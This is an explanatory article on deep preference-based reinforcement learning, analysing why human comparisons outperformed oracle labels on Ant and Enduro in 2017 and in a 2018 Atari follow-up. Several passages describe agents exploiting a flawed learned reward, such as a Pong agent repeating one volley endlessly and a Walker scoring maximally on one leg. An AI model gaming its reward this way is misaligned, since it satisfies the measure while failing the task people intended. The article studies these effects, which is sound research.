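# When human feedback beat oracle labels in deep preference-based reinforcement learning

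## How agents learn from comparisons, and what an oracle label is

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on comparisons between pieces of its own behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs someone to write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does. In a video game, the score can be the reward. It is not clear what rule to write for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table, but a person who watches two attempts can usually tell which went better. Preference-based methods learn a reward function from these judgements.

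Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games that already had reward functions, which they hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure what it had learned. For comparison, they also replaced the people with a program, an "oracle", that compared pieces of behaviour by looking up the hidden reward. One would expect the oracle to be the better teacher, and on most tasks it did as well as the people or slightly better. On two tasks, a walking robot called Ant and the racing game Enduro, the agents that learned from people scored higher. How surprising this is depends on what an oracle label contains and how training uses it.

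At each step an agent receives an observation from its environment, such as the screen of a game, and sends an action, such as a push on the joystick. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The reward is the number that follows each step, and the return is the total reward over a stretch of play, usually with later rewards counted slightly less. The learner is the algorithm that adjusts the policy to raise the return. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for the robots and a synchronous version of A3C for Atari. The reward function that comes with a benchmark is its task reward, and the total task reward an agent collects is its task return.

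### The training loop

The loop begins with an agent acting at random. Software records its behaviour and cuts the recording into clips, 1.5 seconds long for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari. There are too many possible pairs of clips to compare them all, so the next step is to select which pairs to show a labeler. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and trained three reward networks to predict which clip in each pair would be preferred. They kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

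The labeler then watches the two clips and answers that the left is better, the right is better, they tie, or they can't tell. A tie goes into the database as an even split between the clips, while a "can't tell" removes the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. The clips generally begin from different states, which complicates the comparison. One may begin with a robot on its back and the other with a robot in mid-stride.

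Next, a neural network learns to assign rewards that agree with the labels collected so far. The agent treats the network's output, called the learned reward, as it would a game score, and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. In the 2017 experiments, human labels covered less than 1% of what the agents did, so the network supplied the reward for the rest. The agent, now slightly better, produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. In practice, the acting, labeling and fitting run at the same time.

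Labels arrive fastest at the start of training, when the network has no comparisons to learn from, and then gradually slow down. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. Labeling still has to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the network only to comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent in Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. This happened because the network had captured only part of the task reward, which the agent then maximized.

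### From labels to a reward function

To fit a reward function to comparisons one needs a formula that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It makes the probability that a labeler prefers the first clip depend on the learned reward summed over each clip:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

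Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is the learned reward. Suppose the learned rewards add up to 3 in the first clip and 1 in the second. The predicted probability that the labeler picks the first clip is then $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted odds of a win.

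Sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, since only the difference enters the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, makes the general point that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the network's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before passing it to the learner.

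The network starts with poor predictions and improves them by reducing the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{labeled pairs}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{2} \mu(i) \log \hat P_i$$

Here $\hat P_1$ is the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first clip, and $\hat P_2 = 1 - \hat P_1$ is the probability for the second. The label is the pair $\mu = (\mu(1), \mu(2))$, which is (1, 0) if the labeler chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, the loss is about 0.13 if the labeler picks the first clip, because the network already gave that choice a high probability. If the labeler picks the second, the loss is 2.13 and the correction to the two sums is larger. A tie gives a loss of 1.13, which the network can reduce only by moving the two sums closer together.

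In the formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows, but people occasionally press the wrong key even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 in the example to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. The rest of the method is still in use, and *PrefMoE* (2026) starts from the same formula and loss.

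### What the oracle computes

An oracle label comes from a program that adds up the task reward $r$ in each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum:

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

If the sums are equal, the label is a tie. Some papers call these labels synthetic, and others, such as *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), attribute them to a "scripted teacher". The definition has hardly changed, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses it for all its main experiments. The word "oracle" is used less consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses it for the human labeler, who can make mistakes.

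In the 2017 experiments, $r$ differed slightly from the benchmarks' standard reward. The robot tasks normally penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torques. They also replaced the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over with a penalty for falling, because an early ending is itself a hint about the task. The Atari oracle likewise applied a penalty where a game would have ended, except in Pong.

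An oracle label shows which clip has the higher task reward, but not how much higher. The oracle gives the same label whether it compares a clip worth 10 with one worth 11 or with one worth 100. A labeler who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the task reward in the formula, would pick the 11 over the 10 about 73% of the time and the 100 over the 10 practically always. Over many repetitions, the labeler's rate of mistakes would therefore reveal the size of the gap. Because the oracle makes no mistakes, its labels don't provide this information.

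Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With unlimited comparisons of clips and noise of exactly the Bradley-Terry form, the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Noiseless comparisons never determine the reward's overall scale, and in some environments they determine only its order and zero point, so a noisy labeler is more informative in this respect. The result depends heavily on the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and real people's errors may not take that form.

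The lost margin matters when chance is involved. Take a choice between a sure 10 and a coin flip between nothing and a larger prize. The agent should refuse the coin flip if the prize is 11, since it is worth 5.5 on average, but accept it if the prize is 100, since it is then worth 50. The three outcomes rank in the same order in both cases. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that order alone is not enough to find the best policy in environments with randomness. Many comparisons together can recover some of the margin that each one loses, since a clip that contains two events worth 10 beats a single event worth 11 and loses to one worth 100. How much they recover depends on which clips the agent produces.

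An oracle label loses more information when two clips tie. Where rewards are rare, both clips often contain none, and the oracle then returns a tie even if the agent was about to score in one clip and was stuck against a wall in the other. Christiano and colleagues report that this was relatively common in the sparser Atari games. They add that ties never made up a large majority of the data and remain informative as long as they are not too frequent. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead defines an oracle that gives any exact tie to the second clip, which would turn two clips without reward into a confident but meaningless preference. Its tasks give reward densely, so this should seldom happen there.

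### What "upper bound" can mean

The experiments compare up to three ways of training the same agent. With human labels, people compare the clips. With oracle labels, a program compares them, and the rest of the training loop is the same. In the third condition, the agent receives the task reward at every step, without clips or labels. All agents are scored by task return. *B-Pref* divides each agent's return by that of an agent trained directly on the task reward, so a value of 1 means the two performed equally well.

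In theory, direct training should work best, followed by oracle labels and then human labels. Direct training supplies an exact number for every step, oracle labels supply only the order of some selected pairs, and human labels supply that order with errors. The scoring also favours the oracle, because agents are scored on the same quantity the oracle uses to compute its labels, and the human labellers have never seen it. Researchers therefore often treat the oracle as an upper bound on what human labels can achieve, but "upper bound" can refer to three different claims.

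The agreement claim, that no labeler agrees with the task reward more often than the oracle does, is true by definition, so no experiment can refute it. A very careful person could match the oracle but not exceed it.

The return claim is that no labeler trains an agent to a higher task return than the oracle does. This claim is empirical and does not follow from the agreement claim. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) makes a similar inference about training directly on the task reward, which it includes as an upper bound because it scores every agent by that reward. The inference would be sound if learners always found the best policy for the reward they receive, since the best policy for the task reward has the highest task return by definition. But real learners search by trial and error for a limited number of steps and can miss that policy. With oracle labels, the learner also never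 receives the task reward itself, only a network's estimate of it, inferred from the oracle's rankings of some clips. A labeler who departs from the task reward in the right way might make the learner's search easier.

Reward shaping means deliberately rewarding intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues noted before presenting any results that human feedback "might provide a better-shaped reward", and they use shaping to explain their results on both Ant and Enduro.

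The judgement claim is that no labeler produces behaviour that people would consider better than the oracle does. It assumes that the task reward captures what people want, which can easily be false. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, an agent that learned from the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from a human trainer (the authors did this labeling themselves), the robot learned to walk on both. Most people would call that an improvement, but it could not raise the task return because the one-legged walk already had the maximum score. Walker is therefore evidence against the judgement claim but not against the return claim. Ant and Enduro are evidence against the return claim, because there the agents trained by people collected more of the reward from which the oracle had computed its labels.

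## The 2017 experiments on Ant and Enduro

Christiano and colleagues trained agents under all three conditions on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and plotted the task return during training. Human labels clearly outperformed oracle labels on one robot task and outperformed training on the game score in one Atari game. The strength of this evidence depends on the results from the other thirteen tasks and on how many agents each curve represents.

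### Eight robots

The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Five of them (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant) have to travel to the right. Reacher, an arm, has to keep its tip near a target, and the last two, a single and a double pendulum, have to stay upright. For each robot, people made 700 comparisons, while the oracle made 350, 700 or 1,400.

Compared with the three oracle budgets, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 to 700 oracle labels, depending on the robot. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched direct training on all eight robots, although training on a learned reward was less stable and its results varied more.

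Ant was the exception. Christiano and colleagues write that human feedback "significantly outperformed" the oracle's on this task. They give no figure for the gap and report no statistical test, so "significantly" has its everyday meaning. They attribute the advantage to having asked the labelers to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which they say turned out to be useful reward shaping.

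Ant's task reward already included a bonus for staying upright, which complicates this explanation because the oracle favoured upright robots too. The paper mentions this, but says only that the simple hand-written bonus "was not as useful". A likely reason is that the labelers had instructions to put posture ahead of speed, whereas the task reward added posture to other terms. Under the task reward, a clip of a robot scrambling quickly along the ground could therefore rank above a clip of one standing still.

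### Seven Atari games

The games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and SpaceInvaders. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game. A black rectangle covered the score, since an agent could otherwise have read its reward from the screen. In Enduro, another rectangle covered the speedometer.

The number of oracle labels is less clear. Christiano and colleagues write that they used 350, 700 or 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots. But in the same passage they describe results with 3,300 oracle labels, and they compare the results from 5,500 human labels with those from "40% fewer" oracle labels, which is also 3,300. Every Atari run also began with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's clips, so a run with 350 labels would have ended before the first batch was complete. Christiano and colleagues probably carried the robot numbers over by mistake. The oracle runs relevant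 to the comparison had 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 oracle labels were enough to match or nearly match direct training. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually came close to the performance of direct training but took longer. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they never matched it, but they did improve. The SpaceInvaders agent often passed the first level, and the Breakout agent scored 20, or 50 with enough labels.

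On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. Human labels clearly failed on Qbert. The agent trained on them never learned to beat the first level, though training on oracle labels worked almost as well as training on the game's score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, a post on DeepMind's website, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) list both Qbert and Breakout among the games where the method "failed to work at all". Christiano and colleagues' paper reports no such failure on Breakout, so human labels may have done more than slightly worse than oracle labels there.

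In Enduro the player drives a racing car and has to overtake others. An agent that starts with random actions rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. A3C, the learner for all seven games, struggled for this reason with both the score and oracle labels. The human labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, in the authors' words "essentially shaping the reward and thus outperforming A3C in this game". Leike and colleagues call the results superhuman but don't give a score.

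Christiano and colleagues explicitly claim that human labels beat A3C trained on the score in Enduro. That human labels also beat the oracle follows from their remark that the game was similarly hard to learn from oracle labels. They add that the human-trained agent did about as well as DQN, a different learning algorithm that reaches that level from the score alone. The score therefore contained enough information to learn the game, and the human labels helped by getting around a weakness of A3C. With a better learner, their advantage might disappear.

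### When oracle labels beat the task reward

On the robots, agents trained on 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than agents trained on the task reward itself, even though each label was computed from that reward and contained less information. Christiano and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that the learned reward may be slightly better shaped, because the fitting procedure gives positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

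In the published reviews of Christiano and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the result "highly unexpected" and thought that comparisons of short clips, labelled using the true reward, should do strictly worse than the true reward itself. The reviewer asked for a more rigorous analysis and was not satisfied by the explanation that the learned reward was smoother. Another reviewer suspected that people judge clips by something like value, the reward they expect to follow, and that this might act as reward shaping where comparisons beat the true reward. That could apply to human labels, but it can't explain the oracle's success, because the oracle counts only the reward inside the clip.

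In the version in the conference proceedings, Christiano and colleagues also suggest that the difference may come from subtle changes in the relative scale of rewards or from entropy regularization, a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, which keeps an agent exploring. They added this bonus for robots that learned from a reward network, because a changing reward calls for more exploration. It was the only setting they adjusted in TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots. If the agents trained directly on the task reward had no such bonus, or a smaller one, some of the advantage of oracle labels may have come from better exploration rather than from the labels.

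A separate experiment makes it less surprising that a less informative signal can train a better agent. Christiano and colleagues replaced the oracle's comparisons with the total task reward of each clip, and trained the network to predict that number. The totals show which of two clips earned more reward and by how much, while a comparison shows only which earned more. On the robots, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the scale of the rewards varies so much that the network had trouble predicting the totals. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

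There is also a little outside evidence for shaping. In *learning from human preferences*, an independent reimplementation of the method, Matthew Rahtz trained a Pong agent on oracle labels and watched the reward network's predictions. The network seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives points only when a player misses it. Rahtz offers this as an impression from a graph and did not measure whether it helped the agent. If it is right, a reward network can learn to reward an intermediate step without human labels.

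OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, says that feedback sometimes beats the normal reward "because the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward". But on the robot tasks, training on oracle labels also beat training on the normal reward, with no human involved. Beating the normal reward is therefore weak evidence that people contributed anything oracle labels would not. The oracle run with the same number of labels is a better control.

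Ant passes this test. Both groups of Ant agents learned from a reward network, with the same rescaling and exploration bonus, so none of these explains the difference between the groups. Enduro also passes, though less explicitly, because A3C still had difficulty overtaking when it learned from a reward network fitted to oracle labels.

### What one run can establish

Each human-feedback curve in the paper comes from a single training run, while the oracle and task-reward curves average five runs on the robots and three on the games. Training depends heavily on chance, from the network's initial weights to the actions the agent happens to try, so two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. Neither the text nor the captions give the spread between runs, which a reader would need to judge whether an advantage was due to chance.

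Some arithmetic shows how easily luck could produce a win somewhere. Suppose that human and oracle labels were equally good on every robot. A single human run would then beat all five oracle runs one time in six, since any of the six is equally likely to come out on top. Over eight robots, the chance of at least one such win is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^8 \approx 0.77$$

For seven games with three oracle runs each, the probability is about 0.87. Human labels were usually slightly worse than the oracle's, which lowers these figures, but it still wouldn't be surprising for human feedback to win on one robot and one game out of fifteen tasks.

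A large win would be harder to attribute to chance. Its size can be measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. If the runs follow a bell curve and human runs vary as much as oracle runs, a single human run must be about three standard deviations above the average of five oracle runs to pass the conventional 5% test. With only three oracle runs, it must be about five above, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Choosing the best of fifteen tasks after seeing the results increases the required gap further. The Ant result may well be large enough, but the published account doesn't include the numbers needed to check.

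Two more human runs of every Atari game would have cost less than $1,000. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take about five hours, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari run costs about $25. Time seems to have been a tighter constraint than money, since they give it as the reason an author labeled Reacher and Cheetah. Using an author affects the estimate that human labels are at least half as efficient as the oracle's, because an author, unlike the contractors, knows how the algorithm uses the labels. It doesn't affect the results on Ant or Enduro, where contractors did the labeling.

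Uneven labeling probably worked against the human runs. The oracle answers immediately and keeps to the planned schedule, while contractors signed up for time slots and worked at irregular rates. The Hopper curve is irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. A burst of labels can cover a narrow range of situations and leave others with hardly any. This could do more damage on Atari, where the network trained only on the latest 3,000 labels and a burst would push out older ones. Contractors labeling the same run could also disagree. These problems may explain some of the cases where people did worse than the oracle, but they make the wins on Ant and Enduro harder to dismiss.

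The changes to the robot tasks may instead have helped the human labelers. Because a fall no longer ended the episode, the task had lost a hint to stay upright, which labelers who put posture first could easily supply. They might have had less to add on the standard Ant. Removing the torque penalty also helped them, because the task return would otherwise have included a term that only the oracle could judge. The human and oracle runs used the same modified tasks, so the comparison is fair, but it may not hold for the standard versions.

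In a single run on Ant, an agent trained on human labels collected more task reward than the average agent trained by the oracle. This refutes the strictest form of the return claim, that no labeler ever does better than the oracle's average. But one run doesn't show that human labels would do better again if someone repeated it, or that they are better on average, which is what most people would take "outperformed" to mean.

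The evidence for Enduro is somewhat stronger because A3C's failure there was systematic. If A3C does badly because random driving seldom leads to overtaking, it should do badly in most runs, so a single good run with human labels is less likely to be a fluke. There is no such independent reason to expect the oracle to fail on Ant. The explanation from upright posture is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports no run in which labelers judged Ant without the instruction about posture.

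### Attempts to reproduce the results

Rahtz describes the reimplementation in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). It took eight months as a side project and about $850 of computing. Near the end, he went back to his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and ran three new copies of a job that had worked before. Only one succeeded, so a single run could have made the method look either reliable or useless. He concludes that every run needs repeating with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in training, and he quotes a warning that even five seeds may not be enough.

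Rahtz's project doesn't repeat the comparison between people and the oracle, because its dot and Pong agents learned only from oracle labels and its Enduro agent learned only from human labels. The Enduro agent's goal was to stay level with other cars. Christiano and colleagues had trained the same behaviour with about 1,300 labels of their own, as a demonstration of goals that the score doesn't reward. Their agent kept almost exactly even with moving cars for much of an episode but became confused when the background changed, so Rahtz set a time limit that ended the game before the weather could change. With that limit, *learning from human preferences* puts the whole process at about two and a half hours, including an hour to collect the first 500 labels.

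This confirms that a person can steer an Enduro agent with a modest number of comparisons, which makes the 2017 result more believable. It doesn't show whether people would again beat the oracle at overtaking. Rahtz also points out that the labels covered nearly every position the car could take on the track. The network may have memorized which positions the labeler liked, in which case success in Enduro is weak evidence of how well a learned reward extends to situations no one has labeled.

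OpenAI later released its own tools for the method as RL-Teacher. OpenAI's *gathering human feedback* describes the package as containing a reward predictor, an example agent and a web app for collecting people's feedback. These give an outside group much of what it would need to run Ant again with several sets of labelers. For Enduro, the closest thing to a second test comes from some of the same researchers. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested the game again with a learner based on DQN, the algorithm that could already learn it from the score.

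## What the labelers were told to prefer

Christiano and colleagues explain both wins by reward shaping, but they don't separate their own part in it from the contractors'. Shaping is explicit if the researchers named a useful intermediate step in the instructions and the contractors only had to recognise it, and implicit if the contractors rewarded such a step on their own initiative. The difference matters because anyone who can write an intermediate step into the instructions can probably also write it into a program, so explicit shaping would not show that people contributed something a program could not. The instructions, which are in an appendix to the paper, settle the question for Ant but only partly for Enduro.

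### Posture before speed on Ant

Contractors were instructed to select the clip in which "better things happen", and a short guide explained what that meant for each robot. For Ant, the robot should first of all be standing upright or, failing that, have its centre as high as possible. Speed to the right was only a tie-breaker. For Hopper and Walker, movement to the right came first and height was the tie-breaker. For Swimmer and Cheetah, the guide mentioned only speed.

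The shaping on Ant was therefore explicit. The researchers had already put standing first, so the contractors didn't need to work out that a robot has to stand before it can walk well. On Hopper and Walker, where speed came first, human labels had no clear advantage over the oracle's. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because Ant also has a different body, with four legs and eight motorised joints.

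Giving labelers instructions that depart from the task reward doesn't help in itself. Labelers for Reacher were told to rate a clip in which the arm was near its target part of the time and far away the rest below one in which it stayed at an intermediate distance throughout. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, as the paper's description suggests, two such clips can earn the same total. Yet human labels didn't clearly outperform oracle labels on Reacher.

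Why the instruction helped more than the upright bonus in the task reward depends on how the benchmark defines that bonus. Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the current documentation from the organisation that maintains the benchmark, gives the reward at each step as

$$r = \text{healthy bonus} + \text{forward speed} - \text{torque cost} - \text{contact cost}$$

The bonus is 1 point and the speed is in metres per second. The contact cost, a penalty for large forces on the body, can't exceed about 0.04 points with the default settings. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque cost, so the reward consists almost entirely of the bonus and the speed.

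"Healthy" is also a looser condition than "upright". An Ant is healthy if the centre of its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground, in any orientation. A robot on its back can get the full bonus if its torso is high enough, although a contractor would see at once that it had fallen over.

In 2017 the bonus may not have affected the oracle's labels. According to the documentation's version history, the software had a bug before version 5 and gave the bonus on every step, whether or not the robot was healthy. This made little difference in ordinary training, where the episode ended once the robot became unhealthy, but Christiano and colleagues had removed that rule. If their version had the bug, the bonus added the same amount to both clips in every comparison and cancelled out. Only the penalty that replaced the early ending would then have favoured healthy robots, and the paper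 doesn't give its size.

An invented example shows how the instruction and the task reward can disagree. Suppose that each clip has 30 steps, which is 1.5 seconds at the benchmark's default settings. In one clip, the Ant stands upright and creeps to the right at 0.2 metres per second. In the other, it lies on its back with its torso 30 centimetres above the ground and slides to the right at 1.5 metres per second. Both robots get the bonus, so the upright clip and the fallen clip are worth, without the small contact cost,

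$$30 \times (1 + 0.2) = 36 \quad \text{and} \quad 30 \times (1 + 1.5) = 75$$

The oracle picks the robot on its back, while a contractor who follows the guide picks the one standing up, because under the guide no amount of speed makes up for a fall. If the fallen robot's torso were below 20 centimetres, it would lose the bonus in the current version of the benchmark, but its clip would still be worth 45. The oracle would prefer the upright robot only if falling reduced the reward by more than 1.3 points per step, the difference in speed.

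This kind of disagreement disappears when both robots are upright, because the guide and the task reward then both rank the faster one higher. As the agent learns to stand, more pairs show two upright robots, and the contractors' labels should come closer to the oracle's. That would explain how an instruction that ranks speed below posture could lead to a higher task return. The labels strongly reward standing early in training, then reward speed once the agent can stand.

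A program could probably have ranked most pairs as the instruction does if the task reward had included an upright-torso bonus larger than any difference in speed between clips. Christiano and colleagues' remark that the simple hand-written bonus was less useful therefore applies only to that bonus, which was small and tested height instead of orientation.

### Passing cars in Enduro

Before labeling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, since short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. The guide for Enduro told them to favour passing as many cars as possible and not being passed. A separate entry covered "even mode", in which the agent should stay level with other cars and overtaking was as bad as being overtaken. For BeamRider, Qbert, Seaquest and SpaceInvaders, the guide also weighed events against each other, calling successes "good" and hits or falls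 "very bad". The entry for overtaking in Enduro had no such weights and didn't mention getting closer to a car.

A contractor who took the entry literally would have called two clips a tie if neither showed a car passing another. The labelers who rewarded progress towards passing went beyond that wording, although the general request to pick the clip with better events left room for it. Enduro is therefore a better candidate for implicit shaping than Ant. But the evidence is a remark in the paper, which doesn't report how many labels rewarded progress or include a run without those labels.

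How much these labels could add depends on how the game awards points, and published accounts differ. The 2017 explanation holds only if rewards are rare at first, but Ibarz and colleagues write that an Enduro player earns points continuously, in proportion to the car's speed. The Farama Foundation's *Enduro*, which documents the game for the Arcade Learning Environment, the software the agents play in, lists one point for each vehicle overtaken. *AA228 Final Report*, a student project by Schleede, Hsieh and Share (2018), adds that the player loses a point for each car that overtakes, but that the total can't fall below zero.

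If points accrued with speed, the agent would receive more reward as soon as it accelerated, long before it overtook anyone, and the oracle would already prefer the faster of two clips. People who rewarded progress would then add little, and the 2017 explanation would not account for their advantage.

If points come only from overtaking, the oracle labels most early pairs as ties, while a person can still see which driver is catching up. That would explain why human feedback beat the oracle labels.

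The evidence suggests that Enduro awards points for overtaking. Schleede and colleagues tried holding down each of the nine joystick actions for a whole game, and only accelerating without steering earned anything, a net 16 points. Two of the other actions accelerate while steering, so they should also have earned something if speed were worth points. The students also trained an agent with A2C, the synchronous version of A3C, and it never received a net reward. Ibarz and colleagues, comparing their results with those from 2017, list an Enduro score of 0 for A3C trained on comparisons, evidently the oracle's. It is hard to see how an agent that moved at all could score 0 if points accrued continuously.

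For a good driver, though, continuous scoring is a reasonable approximation. The expert whose games Ibarz and colleagues used as demonstrations averaged 641 points over about 8,400 steps, or 1.9 points per 25-step clip. At that rate the score rises fairly steadily, and a faster car overtakes more often. Ibarz and colleagues mention the scoring to explain why their reward network fitted the Enduro labels poorly. Very similar clips can differ by a point, which forces the oracle to choose between them, as it would if one clip showed two cars being overtaken and the other showed three. The wording may also have come from the game's on-screen odometer, which MobyGames' *Enduro* describes, but according to the documentation distance isn't part of the reward.

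Some of the useful shaping in Enduro could have been explicit in the researchers' wording, if Schleede and colleagues are right about the floor at zero. Near the start of a game, a slow driver has no points to lose. If five cars overtake the agent in one clip and none do in the other, both clips are worth zero and the oracle returns a tie. But the guide told contractors that being passed was bad, so one who followed it to the letter would pick the clip in which no car overtook the agent. Such labels would teach the agent to drive faster, which it needs to learn before it can overtake anyone.

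Their project also shows that such a hint can come from a program. The agent was stuck in what they called a "no-progress loop", because it had to pass cars to get rewards and needed rewards to learn to pass cars. They got some of their agents out of it by starting them with a preference for accelerating. Their best agent, a very simple network, scored 65 points, compared with 16 for holding down the accelerator. This is far below DQN's score, but it supports the idea that the main obstacle is getting started.

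### Judging only what the clip shows

The instructions also told contractors to judge each clip only by what they saw in it. In the Atari games, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. If a clip began after the agent had died, they could treat it as "purely average play".

A reviewer suggested that people judge clips by the reward they expect to follow. A contractor who did this would mark down a clip in which the agent had just died, because its prospects are poor, but the guide classed such a clip as neutral. Contractors who followed the guide would therefore have judged more like the oracle.

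The rule still allows shaping, since a contractor can see that a robot is upright or that a car is catching up. In Enduro, catching up earns no points until the agent passes the other car, so a contractor who rewards it is giving credit for the pass that will probably follow. On Ant, the researchers had already made this judgement when they put posture first, so the contractors could reward standing without thinking about what it would lead to.

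### The missing control

The contractors were people following the written guide, while the oracle was a program following the task reward, so they differed in two ways at once. Separating the effects of these differences would require a program that labels clips according to the guide, but Christiano and colleagues report no such run.

The program for Ant would be short. The simulator records the torso's height and its orientation, which is stored as a quaternion of four numbers $(w, x, y, z)$. The quantity $1 - 2(x^2 + y^2)$ is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down. The program could first compare how much of each clip the robot spent upright, then the average height, then the distance travelled to the right. The programmer would have to resolve one ambiguity, because the guide gives both height and speed as the criterion when neither robot is upright.

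The released *rl-teacher* package can already train agents on oracle labels as well as human ones, so a researcher could replace the oracle's calculation with one that follows the written guide and repeat the experiment many times without paying a labeler. If agents trained this way matched the human-trained Ant and beat the oracle-trained agents, the instruction would be enough to explain the result. If they did clearly worse than the human-trained Ant over repeated runs, people must have contributed something beyond the wording, perhaps by recognising a robot about to fall.

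Enduro would need two such programs. A literal one would count the cars the agent passed and subtract those that passed it, letting the total go below zero. The other would also give credit for closing the gap to the next car. If the literal program trained A3C as well as the contractors did, the guide's wording would be enough to explain their success. If only the program with the extra credit did, that would be good evidence that the contractors' own idea of progress made the difference. Both programs are harder to write than the Ant one because they have to locate the other cars on the screen or in the game's memory.

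## The 2018 follow-up on nine Atari games

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues compared human and oracle labels again, with a different learner and more games. They kept the seven games from 2017 except SpaceInvaders, which they dropped because they had no recordings of an expert playing it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent must explore a lot before it finds any reward. Human labels beat oracle labels only in BeamRider and did clearly worse in three games. The losses are more informative than the win because Ibarz and colleagues examined the reward functions behind them.

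### A learner that starts from demonstrations

The new learner was based on DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN stores past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues used a version called DQfD, introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which also learns from recordings of a person playing. Before the agent starts playing, DQfD trains its estimates to rate the person's action above the alternatives by a fixed margin, and the recordings stay in the buffer throughout training. In 41 of 42 Atari games, DQfD did better over the first million steps than a similar learner without demonstrations.

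The expert was a game tester who recorded three to nine rounds of each game. The quality of play varied a lot. The tester averaged 89,210 points in Qbert but only 38 in Breakout, and lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

After learning from the recordings, the agent repeated the usual loop of acting, labeling and fitting 500 times, with 100,000 steps each time. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and shorter ones used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Contractors provided labels only for the two longest schedules. They had no experience of reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, were told to judge only what a clip showed. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which the full schedule takes a person about nine hours.

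The human runs were at a disadvantage because labels arrived less often, regardless of how well the contractors judged. The oracle provided labels after every block of training, whereas contractors labeled about every six hours, or once every twelve blocks. An agent could therefore exploit a mistake in the learned reward for over a million steps before anyone could correct it.

### One win and three clear losses

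In BeamRider, the player shoots enemy ships and tries not to get shot. Ibarz and colleagues say the advantage of human feedback there is "probably" due to implicit reward shaping, but they don't name the behaviour the contractors encouraged or test the explanation.

The contractors may have punished lost lives. The oracle applied a penalty when a game ended, but apparently not for each earlier lost life. The 2017 guide called getting shot "very bad", so a labeler who followed it would have punished every hit. An agent that survives longer has more time to shoot. If the contractors in 2018 used the same guide, this shaping would have come from explicit guidance.

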